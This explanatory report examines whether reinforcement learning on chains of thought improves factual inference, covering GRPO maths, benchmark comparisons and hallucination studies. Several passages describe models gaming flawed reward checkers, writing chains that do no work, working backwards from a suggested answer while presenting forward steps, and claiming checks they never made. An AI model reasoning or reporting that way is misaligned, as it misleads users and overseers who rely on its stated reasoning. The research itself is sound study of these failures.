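# Whether reinforcement learning on chain of thought improves factual inference

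## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long stretch of working, called a chain of thought or chain, before it answers. Developers build such models largely with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts, a scorer rates each one, and training makes the well-rated attempts more likely. In the standard method, the rating depends almost entirely on whether the final answer is right. This has worked very well in mathematics. The company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that one of its models rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for high-school students, over a single training run.

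A model can correctly name a novelist's country of birth by inferring it from other facts, by recalling it, or by guessing, and it can write an equally persuasive chain of thought in each case. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, describe conflicting results from two developers. DeepSeek's reasoning model did better than its predecessor on a test of factual questions, while OpenAI found that its o3 model hallucinated (presented false statements as fact) more than the earlier o1. The question is whether reinforcement learning on chains of thought improves inference from facts or something else that also produces right answers and convincing prose.

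### How a language model stores and retrieves facts

A language model is a network of billions of numerical weights, arranged in layers. In pretraining, its first round of training, it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) over an enormous body of text, and each error adjusts the weights slightly. Weights that favour "German" after "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" predict better than weights that don't, so facts accumulate in the weights as a by-product. These facts are the model's parametric knowledge, as opposed to facts it looks up in a document or with a search engine.

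Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, summarise the usual account of retrieval. Early layers combine the pieces of a name into one internal representation, and further layers add what the weights store about that person. The model then uses the relation in the question ("mother tongue") to select the attribute. Recall can sometimes depend heavily on a single neuron. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, found one such neuron for Barack Obama in the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. When they reversed and amplified its signal, their recall score for Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while recall about Donald Trump barely changed. They found the same kind of selective loss for 131 of 200 entities, though the effects were weaker in other models. Hochman and colleagues, working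 on two other models, found that most facts needed several layers and that a second set of layers could usually retrieve the same facts. The findings are compatible, since one neuron can give access to information that is stored in many places. There is still no general way to inspect a model's internals and tell how it reached an answer, and most tests in this field rely on behaviour.

A model can store a fact and still fail to recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Given the passage leading up to a fact, the frontier models GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could complete it 95–98% of the time. But when asked plain questions without a chain of thought, they failed to recall 25–33% of the facts. The test was strict, since a fact counted as known only if the model could answer in two phrasings and in both directions.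 For example, it had to say both where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

Researchers call a question that requires joining two facts a two-hop question, and they call the thing that connects the facts the bridge entity. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They found an internal representation of Texas, the bridge entity, on the way to "Austin". When they replaced it with the representation of California, the model wrote "Sacramento", which shows that it was making a two-step inference without writing out the first step. They also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas and operates at the same time. Inference without written steps is unreliable, though. Kim, Choe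 and colleagues (2026), in *Bridge Routing Heads*, tested the open model Llama 3.1 70B on 10,059 English two-hop questions. They chose questions for which the model had answered both component questions correctly and had failed when they deleted a necessary part of the two-hop question. Asked for the answer alone, the model got 3,538 right, about 35%.

### What a chain of thought adds

A model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Once the chain contains "Bram Stoker wrote *Dracula*", a two-hop question about the author of *Dracula* becomes a one-hop question about Stoker. This is the intuitive reason to expect chains to help with inference.

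A chain can also help simply by being long. The network does a limited amount of computation for each token, so a longer text allows more computation before the answer, whatever the text contains. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Thinking to Recall* by replacing the chains of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a set of hard factual questions was 20.6% with no chain and 26.2% with the repeated sentence, so some of a chain's benefit evidently doesn't depend on its content. Real chains did better still.

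### The training loop

Reinforcement learning on chains repeats a short cycle. The numbers below are the ones DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, the model in the AIME example.

1. Take a question whose right answer is on file and have the model respond to it 16 times. The model picks its tokens partly at random, so the chains and answers differ.
2. Have a program check each final answer. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* describes it. DeepSeek added a reward for putting the working between the required markers.
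3. Compare each response's reward with the average of the 16.
4. Adjust the weights so that the responses above the average become likelier, chain and answer together, and those below it become less likely.
5. Go on with the adjusted model. DeepSeek processed 32 questions at each step, for 10,400 steps.

This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, while a process reward also depends on the steps of the chain. GRPO, the rule DeepSeek used for the third and fourth steps, affects what the training favours, but the cycle is similar under other rules.

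Suppose the question is where the author of *Dracula* was born, and 4 of the 16 responses end in "Ireland" and 12 in "Romania". An outcome reward gives the four correct responses the same score, and the update makes them more likely, even though they may have reached the answer differently. One may have identified Bram Stoker and recalled his birthplace, another may have wrongly credited the book to another Irishman, and a third may have rambled and then guessed.

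### Imitation, cold starts and distillation

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the main alternative to reinforcement learning, trains the model to reproduce supplied example texts token by token. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the text itself and only the score comes from outside. A model trained with SFT can learn the style of a good chain of thought without the ability behind it. Reinforcement learning can instead lead a model to produce anything that scores well, including things no example would have shown it.

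Most developers combine SFT with reinforcement learning. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes SFT followed by reinforcement learning as the dominant recipe. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to R1-Zero without any SFT first, and the model's chains were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned on thousands of example chains (the "cold start"), then applied reinforcement learning, and then did another round of each. It also made a set of smaller models by distillation, which is SFT on chains written by a stronger model.

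Distilled models write long chains of thought and are called reasoning models, but many of them, including DeepSeek's, were not themselves trained with reinforcement learning on those chains. Yao and colleagues sort reasoning models into those trained with a cold start and reinforcement learning, with reinforcement learning only, and with supervised fine-tuning only, and they find that the groups behave differently on factual questions. A result about a distilled model is evidence about the effect of imitating another model's chains. Measuring the effect of reinforcement learning requires comparing the same model just before and just after it, which published comparisons often don't do.

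### What counts as factual inference

Factual inference means reaching an answer from true facts. The stated facts must be true, the steps must support the answer, and the answer must depend on the facts. A model can violate any of these conditions and still answer correctly. The rest of this report illustrates this with the question *in which country was the author of Dracula born?* The author is Bram Stoker, who was born in Dublin, so the answer is Ireland.

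- A chain might attribute *Dracula* to Sheridan Le Fanu, who wrote an earlier vampire story, and add correctly that Le Fanu came from Dublin. The logic is fine and the answer is right, but the first fact is false.
- A chain might name Stoker, mention that he managed a London theatre, and conclude that he was born in Ireland. Both facts are true. Neither gives any reason to believe the conclusion.
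- A chain might go from Stoker to Dublin to Ireland without a flaw, in a model that would have answered "Ireland" whatever the chain contained. If an experimenter changed "Dublin" to "Cardiff" and the answer stayed the same, the chain was decoration.

The last failure is the hardest to see because nothing in the text looks wrong. Lindsey and colleagues found a related failure in arithmetic. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a calculation involving a cosine it could not compute, and included a suggested answer. The model worked backwards from that answer to an intermediate value that would produce it, then presented the steps in forward order.

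The dependence condition is ambiguous because an answer can depend on facts without depending on the sentences that state them. A model might connect Stoker to Ireland internally, as in the Dallas case, and write the chain afterwards. Editing the chain would then leave the answer unchanged. That would show that the model didn't reach its answer through the written chain, which matters to a reader who wants to check the answer by reading the chain. It wouldn't be enough to show that the model made no inference.

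A shortcut is any way of reaching the answer without making the inference, such as remembering the answer or relying on a statistical association. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) describe two forms of association. The subject of a question may often appear near the answer in the training text, or the wording of the question may favour a common answer regardless of subject, as "the country of" favours "United States". They judged 85% of the questions in one earlier dataset to be open to shortcuts.

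The most obvious association for *Dracula* is misleading, because the title is linked to Transylvania and so to Romania. An answer of "Romania" would be a strong sign that the model relied on association. An answer of "Ireland" is some evidence that it didn't rely on that association, but only weak evidence of inference, because many texts mention *Dracula* and its Irish author together.

Inference and association give the same answer to a second question, *in which country was the author of Things Fall Apart born?* Inference goes through Chinua Achebe to Nigeria. Association also gives Nigeria, where the novel is set and which almost any discussion of it mentions. Both routes predict this answer with about the same confidence, so an evaluator can't tell from a correct answer which route the model used. Questions of this form are common in research; *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform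 Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) has 3,358 items that ask for the birth country of a novel's author. A high score on such a set could reflect a lot of inference or very little, depending on how many of the novels resemble *Dracula* rather than *Things Fall Apart*.

### Counting right answers over several attempts

Because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, researchers often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is right. At k = 1 this is ordinary accuracy. At large k it measures what the model can produce at all, however rarely. (Declining to answer, or abstention, needs separate treatment.)

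The standard formula comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Draw n samples for a question, with n at least k, and count the c that are right. Then

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over all questions. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k that contain no right answer, and subtracting it from 1 leaves the share that contain at least one.

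Suppose a model answers the *Dracula* question 10 times and gets "Ireland" twice, and we want pass@3. There are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to choose three answers, and C(8, 3) = 56 of them include only wrong ones. So we estimate pass@3 as 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. Chen and colleagues show that the estimate would be biased if we instead used the observed accuracy of 0.2 to compute 1 − 0.8³, which gives 0.49.

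Pass@k rewards guessing when a question has few plausible answers. A model that names European countries more or less at random will eventually name Ireland, so at k = 100 it will appear able to answer the question. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes CoT-Pass@K, which counts a sample only if both its chain and its answer are correct. If one of the two "Ireland" responses had wrongly credited the book to Le Fanu, c would drop to 1 and the score would fall from 0.53 to 0.30. The reliability of CoT-Pass@K depends on how accurately a person or an automated grader judges the chains.

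### Three explanations for a gain

If a model answers more factual questions correctly after reinforcement learning on chains of thought, one explanation is that the training has improved its inference, meaning its ability to get from facts to conclusions. Wen and colleagues defend a version of this explanation for mathematics. They argue that correct chains reach right answers more often than incorrect ones do, so rewarding right answers indirectly rewards correct chains.

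Another explanation is that the model recalls more facts from its weights but combines them no better than before. Calderon and colleagues found that chains recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly. Training can also improve recall without a chain. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to models that had to answer one-hop questions immediately. Accuracy on facts that did not appear in the training questions rose by about 27% on average, relative to its starting level. Better inference in a written chain cannot be the cause, because the models wrote no chain and the questions required only one hop. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) points out that when a chain is used for recall, the right reasoning is whatever helps the model retrieve the fact, whether or not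 it is deductive.

One explanation is that the model has learned what a careful derivation looks like and writes one around an answer it reached in some other way. Yao and colleagues offer some support for this in models trained without a cold start. They conclude that such training teaches a shallow reasoning format and does little to connect the chain to the answer, so the final answer sometimes doesn't match the chain. This explanation alone predicts no gain in accuracy, so a real gain must have another cause. It can still explain why chains come to look more trustworthy than they are.

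The explanations come apart when one looks beyond the score.

| Test | Better inference | Better recall | Better-looking text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by type of question | Two-hop questions gain most, even where the model already recalled both facts | One-hop questions gain too | Little or no gain |
| Training without chains | Loses most of the gain | Keeps much of the gain | No gain to keep |
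| Truth of the stated facts | Need not change | Improves | Need not change, though the tone may grow surer |
| Changing a fact in the chain | The answer changes to match | The answer may survive if memory supplies it | The answer stays |
| Close checking of the steps | More steps support the answer | Need not change | The steps read well but fail more often than they seem to |
| Questions like the *Dracula* one | Fewer errors from association | Fewer errors where a missing fact was the obstacle | Errors from association persist |

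These are tendencies, and some cells are less certain than they look. For instance, better recall can raise scores on two-hop questions by supplying a missing premise, so the first row is limited to questions where the model already recalled both facts.

A separate dispute is whether RLVR adds new reasoning paths. Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that it only makes paths the model already had more likely; Wen and colleagues disagree. Either side could be right under any of the three explanations, because training could make a model more likely to use an old inference or to recall an old fact.

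The explanations can also all be true at once. The same training run might make Stoker's birthplace easier to recall, make the model more consistent about going through the author instead of the title, and teach it to say confidently that it double-checked an answer when it hadn't. An evaluator can hope to find out how much of a gain each explanation accounts for, in which models and on which questions.

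## What a reward for the right answer selects for

An outcome reward does not score the quality of the chain of thought, but training can still make sound chains more common if they lead to right answers more often than flawed chains do. That condition is plausible for mathematics and much less certain for factual questions.

### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

GRPO, the rule DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each response i, it expresses the comparison with the group's average as a number called the advantage:

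A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

Here r_i is the response's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The further the advantage is from zero, the more the update raises or lowers the response's probability.

When every reward is 0 or 1, μ is the fraction of right answers and σ is √(μ(1 − μ)). In the earlier example, 4 of 16 responses to the *Dracula* question end in "Ireland", so μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43. Each right response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so if a response falsely states that Sheridan Le Fanu wrote *Dracula* and then ends in "Ireland", the false statement gets +1.73 too. If all 16 responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

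Dividing by σ gives extra weight to rare successes. A single right response among 32 gets an advantage of +5.57, whereas if 16 are right, each gets +1. Schumann and Riezler (2025) point out in *Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA* that these lone successes are also the most likely to have flawed chains. Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division by σ, narrows the difference, but a lone success still gets the largest advantage.

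### The case that right answers favour correct chains

Wen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, GRPO makes correct chains more likely even though the reward depends only on the final answer. They call a chain correct if it is logically accurate and complete. Let p be the share of chains that are correct, α the probability that a correct chain gives the right answer, and β the probability that an incorrect chain does. They assume that α is greater than β, that the group of responses sampled for each question is large enough for the mean and standard deviation of its rewards to be close to their expected values, and that the group contains both right and wrong answers.

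1. A correct chain earns 1 with probability α and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is α. The expected reward of an incorrect chain is β.
2. The mean reward is therefore μ = pα + (1 − p)β.
3. The expected advantage of a correct chain is (α − μ)/σ. Substituting for μ gives (1 − p)(α − β)/σ.
4. The expected advantage of an incorrect chain is (β − μ)/σ, which becomes −p(α − β)/σ.
5. Since p, 1 − p and σ are all positive, the signs depend only on α − β. If α > β, correct chains have a positive expected advantage and incorrect ones a negative one.

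Suppose 30% of chains are correct, and correct chains give the right answer 90% of the time, while incorrect chains give it 20% of the time. Then μ = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41 and σ = √(0.41 × 0.59) ≈ 0.49. The expected advantage is about +1.00 for a correct chain and −0.43 for an incorrect one, so training favours correct chains.

A related result describes where this leads over a long training run. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied checkers that make mistakes, such as software tests that pass faulty programs. Their mathematics carries over if we think of the answer check as an unreliable test of whether the chain is correct. Its true-positive rate is then α and its false-positive rate is β. They call the difference between the two rates J, and they find that the share w of bad responses changes at the rate

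dw/dt = −η (J/σ) w²(1 − w)²

where η is the learning rate. If J is positive, bad responses eventually die out, and a smaller J only makes this slower. If J is negative, they take over. Rad and colleagues trained a small model on Python problems with deliberately corrupted rewards, and its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

So even a small gap between α and β would eventually eliminate chains with flawed reasoning, if the gap lasted. Wen and colleagues expect it to widen as training goes on. But it could shrink, since β rises if the model gets better at a shortcut.

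### When the shortcut earns more

If a correct chain must contain only true facts and support its answer, it will almost never end in a wrong answer. α is then close to 1, and the assumption that α > β seems hard to deny. But a model can't write true facts at will. It can learn a procedure, such as naming a novel's author and then recalling where the author was born, and the procedure will produce false facts whenever recall fails. If each of the two recalls succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the other, the procedure succeeds only 64% of the time.

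The algebra works for any division of responses into two classes, and Wen and colleagues apply it to long and short chains. Here p is the share of chains that attempt the inference through the author, and the rest rely on association. Suppose most training questions resemble the one about *Things Fall Apart*, where the novel is set in its author's country of birth. Association might then be right 70% of the time, and inference through the author 60%.

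With p = 0.3, α = 0.6 and β = 0.7, the mean reward is 0.67 and σ is about 0.47. The expected advantage is about −0.15 for chains that attempt the inference and about +0.06 for chains that use the shortcut. Training therefore favours the shortcut, slowly at first. It would favour the inference instead if the model's recall improved enough to bring α above 0.7, or if the developer added enough questions like the *Dracula* one, where association suggests the wrong country. Wen and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that training may reinforce biases from pretraining when they coincidentally produce right answers.

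### What the averages hide

Even when α is greater than β, the theorem doesn't apply to individual chains. In the first example, an incorrect chain that reaches the right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.41)/0.49, or about +1.20, while a correct chain that ends in a wrong answer gets about −0.83. Incorrect chains have a negative average advantage only because 80% of them give wrong answers. About a third of the rewarded chains (0.14 out of 0.41) are incorrect.

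The average also treats all flawed chains as one class, although some kinds of flaw earn much more reward than others. In the first example, 70% of chains are incorrect. If 10% of all chains use a shortcut that is right 80% of the time, and the other 60% are confused and right 10% of the time, the average β is still 0.2. But the shortcut now has an expected advantage of about +0.79, so it spreads alongside correct reasoning. It starts to decline only when the mean reward passes 0.8, and it never declines on questions where it is always right.

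Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) show in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* that a checker's average error rate can be a poor predictor of the result of training. They trained models to add and subtract decimals with a checker that also rewarded any response containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models mostly still did the arithmetic and put the word in front, and accuracy levelled off below its normal level. When the word was "python", the models began writing Python-like code and inventing its output. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey by Gupta and Joshi (2026), reports that one model finished at 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker. The outcome depended mainly on how common the rewarded pattern was at the start and on whether responses containing it were better or worse than average. In another test, a checker that accepted near misses on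 only one side of the true answer did more harm than one that accepted them on both sides, even though it made fewer mistakes at the start.

These checkers rewarded wrong answers, so the damage showed up in accuracy. A shortcut that reaches right answers would leave the score looking healthy.

There is also evidence that false rewards can be fairly harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined naturally occurring gaps in software tests and found that wrong programs that passed the tests did not become more common during training in any of three model families. Stronger tests improved performance on new problems by only 0.20 percentage points. Gupta and Joshi, who reviewed 58 studies, argue that most of the conflicting findings can be explained by whether the model can learn to trigger the checker's mistake. Random errors mostly slow training down, while errors that a model can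 learn to trigger may ruin it. Association seems closer to the second kind, because a model can use it on question after question.

### Mathematics

In mathematics, it is fairly safe to assume that a right answer came from correct reasoning. An answer on the AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a blind guess has a one-in-a-thousand chance of earning a reward. Wen and colleagues used another model to judge the chains of thought behind right answers, and found that the share with correct chains rose steadily during training on problems with whole-number answers.

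β is still well above what blind guessing would give. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, a report from DeepSeek itself, call final-answer rewards an unreliable proxy for correct reasoning, because flawed logic and lucky errors can lead to right answers. They say that models trained this way still often write invalid proofs, and often approve invalid proofs when asked to check them.

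*Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (2025) describes a GRPO-trained model that was asked for the value at 8 of a polynomial equal to n/(n² − 1) at the whole numbers from 2 to 7. The model wrote a meaningless formula and answered 8/63, which is the value of n/(n² − 1) at 8, not the value of the polynomial. The paper attributes this to training that had rewarded such gibberish when it happened to reach the right answer. That is possible, but a single example can't establish it.

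### Open factual questions

Nobody seems to have measured α and β directly for factual questions answered from memory. The closest evidence comes from *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026), which gave models the relevant documents and had people check each step of the chains against them. On questions that required combining facts from Wikipedia passages, 51.6% of the chains with at least one unsupported step still ended in the right answer.

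This is a high estimate of β. It probably overstates the typical value, because Pham and colleagues built the test from chains on which automated judges disagreed. They also counted a step as unsupported if it brought in outside knowledge, even if that knowledge was true. They don't report the corresponding α, so we can't tell from this figure whether the assumption holds.

In a more informative training experiment, they applied GRPO to three sizes of the Qwen3 model, with a reward for how closely the final answer matched the reference. The smallest model's score on the Wikipedia questions rose from 17.7 to 39.1, while the average share of supported steps in its chains fell from about 68% to 64% according to one automated judge and to 65% according to another. The largest model's score rose from 53.2 to 60.2, and its step support fell by one or two points. Only the middle model improved on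 both measures, and its step support rose by about a point at most.

If rewarding right answers strongly favoured sound chains, step support should have risen along with the scores. This test is inexact, because average step support can fall even if more chains are correct from start to finish. But the models were given the documents, which should have made careful inference easier than inference from memory. When a model must also recall the facts, α is likely to be lower.

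### Multiple choice and lucky guesses

Multiple-choice questions are convenient for training because a program can check the answer by comparing letters, but they also make lucky guesses common. In an example from *ContextRL* (2026), a model was shown a picture of two magnets with their south poles facing each other. It misread one pole as north and concluded that the magnets attract, yet still chose the right option. An outcome reward would reinforce the whole response, including the misreading and the wrong conclusion.

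Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, divide β into two parts:

β = (1 − λ)s + λ/n

Here n is the number of options, λ is the weight of random guessing, and s is the model's tendency to choose the right option for other reasons despite flawed reasoning. β is at least λ/n. With four options and pure guessing, β is 0.25, however bad the chains are.

The wrong options, or distractors, affect s. If the *Dracula* question offers Ireland, Japan, Brazil and Peru, a model can eliminate three of them without knowing who wrote the book. If it offers Ireland, Romania, England and Scotland, elimination is much harder, and the book's association with Romania favors a wrong answer. With λ = 0.5, reducing s from 0.9 to 0.3 would lower β from about 0.58 to 0.28.

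Guo and colleagues tested this by cutting ten-option questions to two options. Alongside the right answer, they kept either the distractor that the model chose most often when it was wrong (a strong distractor) or the one it chose least often (a weak one). Qwen2-7B scored 46.98% on ten-option questions after training with strong distractors and 39.87% after training with weak ones. With weak distractors, its responses also became shorter and it quickly learned to answer many of the training questions correctly every time, as one would expect if it had found a way to pick the right answer without reasoning.

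Their remedy is to improve the distractors before training. A model writes a new wrong option, which replaces the weakest existing one if it attracts more of the target model's wrong answers. This repeats for seven rounds. A separate check rejects options that are also right, such as "thiamine" when the answer is "vitamin B1". On medical questions, the share of responses that combined flawed reasoning with a right answer fell from 26% to 11%. Qwen2-7B averaged 42.62% on five medical tests after training on the new options, compared with 40.89% after training on the original ones. The drop in right answers with flawed reasoning is better evidence about reasoning than the small gain in accuracy, which could also come from better recall.

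Schumann and Riezler keep the questions the same but multiply the advantage by the estimated probability that the model's true success rate on a question is higher than 1/n. A lone success on a question the model can't solve reliably then has little effect on training. They trained a small Llama 3 model on multiple-choice mathematics and also tested it on a second set of problems, MATH. With ordinary Dr. GRPO, accuracy on MATH rose from 45.1% to 62.5%, but the share of right answers with correct chains rose only from 45.7% to 46.3%. Right answers with flawed chains had apparently increased about as fast as those with correct chains. With the adjustment, accuracy was almost the same and the share with correct chains reached 50.0%. On the training set, even the ordinary method raised that share from 47.0% to 63.7%, so outcome rewards can favour correct chains in multiple choice too, but the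 benefit didn't carry over well to MATH.

### Correct chains that do no work

The theorem classifies chains as correct or incorrect, regardless of whether the answer depends on them. A model that uses its chain to work out "Ireland" and one that writes the same chain without using it can have identical values of p and α, so GRPO doesn't favor the first. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that training on outcome rewards did not reliably increase how much the answer depended on the chain.

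## Measuring whether factual answers improve

If reinforcement learning on chains of thought improves factual inference, models trained this way should answer more factual questions correctly. The main difficulty in testing this is finding two models that differ only in this training, since correct answers are easy to count.

### Choosing what to compare

Outside researchers can rarely make the ideal before-and-after comparison for models that had a cold start, because developers often release only the finished model. They can make it when a developer applied reinforcement learning directly to a public base model (one that has only been through pretraining). Even then, part of any gain may come from learning how to present an answer, because a base model hasn't learned to follow instructions.

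Some models can answer with their reasoning switched on or off. Comparing the two modes holds model size and training data constant, but it measures the effect of writing a chain of thought, not the effect of reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning improved recall in both modes, that improvement would not show up in the comparison.

Many published comparisons are between two released products, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3. The products may differ in size, pretraining data and how readily they decline to answer, so comparing them helps a customer choose but provides little evidence of what caused a difference in their results.

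### Twelve comparisons on two tests

Yao and colleagues compared models in all these ways. They used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions that its makers chose to be hard for GPT-4, and 17,944 easier questions from TriviaQA. The models had to answer from memory. Another model, Qwen3-32B, graded the answers, so "Brunei" counted as right even when the reference answer was "Abode of Peace", another name for the country. The table gives the percentage of right answers for the comparison model, followed by the reasoning model.

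| Training | Models | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start and reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Cold start and reinforcement learning | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off → on | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| Cold start and reinforcement learning | GLM-4-9B → GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| Cold start and reinforcement learning | GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
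| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-7B → DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| SFT only | Qwen2.5-14B → R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| SFT only | Qwen2.5-32B → R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
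| SFT only | Llama-3.1-8B → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| SFT only | Llama-3.3-70B → R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
| SFT only | Qwen3-14B-Base → Qwen3-14B | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

All four models that had both a cold start and reinforcement learning improved on both tests. The models that had only reinforcement learning mostly got worse, and MiMo-7B's TriviaQA score fell by about two thirds. The distilled models had mixed results on individual tests, but each model's average over the two tests fell by 0.4 to 9.6 points. Some of the smallest differences are probably noise, since chance can easily produce a difference of 0.6 points with 4,326 questions.

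Yao and colleagues conclude that a cold start followed by reinforcement learning reduces hallucination, while either alone increases it. The pattern is consistent, but none of the four comparisons that showed a reduction isolates reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained R1 from V3's base model, which was too expensive for Yao and colleagues to run, so they compared R1 with the ordinary V3, which had already had its own fine-tuning. The Qwen3-32B comparison is between the same model with reasoning off and on. The GLM-4-9B comparison also uses an instruction-tuned model, and the GLM-4-32B-Base comparison measures the cold start and reinforcement learning together. The gains could have come from the cold start, or simply from writing a chain of thought.

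The comparisons for reinforcement learning alone are much cleaner, and they are the ones that show losses. However, developers mostly train such models on formal problems like mathematics, so the results are evidence about how training on mathematics affects factual answers. Reinforcement learning on factual questions could have a very different effect, as it did in the one-hop experiment by Yang, Zang and colleagues. Yao and colleagues also trained no models themselves, and they say a stricter study would have to control the training data and the number of updates.

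### Loops, mismatches and misplaced confidence

Yao and colleagues looked for two failures in the wrong answers. In flaw repetition, the model restates the same mistaken idea in different words, sometimes until it runs out of space. DeepMath-Zero, asked for a line from the television series *House of the Dragon*, kept repeating one invented quotation and never gave an answer. In think-answer mismatch, the final answer differs from the one the chain reached. A distilled model settled on Freddie Keppard as the founder of the jazz band the Red Hot Peppers, then answered "Fred Hager". (The reference answer in the example is Keppard, but the band was actually Jelly Roll Morton's.)

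On TriviaQA, flaw repetition appeared in 14.7% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong answers and mismatch in 4.3%, compared with 5.8% and 1.0% for GLM-4-Z1-32B, which had the full recipe. These failures probably explain some, but not all, of DeepMath-Zero's 20.1-point drop in accuracy. The model got 65.6% of the questions wrong, so the two failures affected at most about 12.5% of all questions. Even if it would have answered all of those correctly without the failures, more than 7 points of the drop would remain.

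The training also probably didn't overwrite much stored knowledge. The average change to a weight was nearly 300 times larger in GLM-4-Z1-32B than in DeepMath-Zero, yet GLM-4-Z1-32B improved. Small changes can still do a lot of damage if they affect how a model searches its memory or when it stops.

Training also affected calibration, which is the match between confidence and accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Yao and colleagues asked each question 10 times and measured confidence as the share of responses that gave the most common answer. The average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-4-Z1-32B but grew from 0.114 to 0.156 for DeepMath-Zero. It also grew for the two SFT-only models they tested, by 0.015 and 0.073.

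Yao and colleagues also argue that the models trained with only half of the recipe partly lost their internal information about uncertainty. Their evidence comes from a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal state at the end of a question to predict whether the answer will be right. They report that its accuracy fell from 54.5% to 34.4% for DeepMath-Zero. There are two reasons to doubt this result. Nine of the ten reported probe accuracies are identical to the same models' TriviaQA scores, which is what a probe would get by predicting "right" every time. And a yes-or-no probe that is right only 34.4% of the time would still carry information, because reversing its predictions would make it right 65.6% of the time.

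### Evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more

Li and Ng (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *The Hallucination Dilemma*. They compared six pairs of models on three tests and found that the reasoning models hallucinated more. In two of the tests, TruthfulQA (817 questions, many of which invite a common misconception) and HalluQA (450 questions in Chinese), another model judged whether each answer was truthful. In the third test, HaluEval (10,000 questions), the model being tested had to pick the true answer from two candidates.

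DeepSeek-R1 did worse than DeepSeek-V3 on all three tests. The share of truthful answers fell from 53.0% to 45.2% on TruthfulQA and from 59.1% to 51.1% on HalluQA, and the share of right choices on HaluEval fell from 70.6% to 51.8%. Yao and colleagues had compared the same two models and found that R1 did better. Since the models were the same, this part of the conflict must come from the tests or from how the researchers ran them.

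The two studies' results may differ because they score answers differently. Yao and colleagues count right answers, so a false answer and a refusal both score zero. Li and Ng count untruthful answers on TruthfulQA and HalluQA, so a model isn't penalized for saying "I don't know". If R1 attempts more questions than V3, it could give both more right answers and more false ones. Neither study reports how often the two models declined to answer, so this explanation is a guess.

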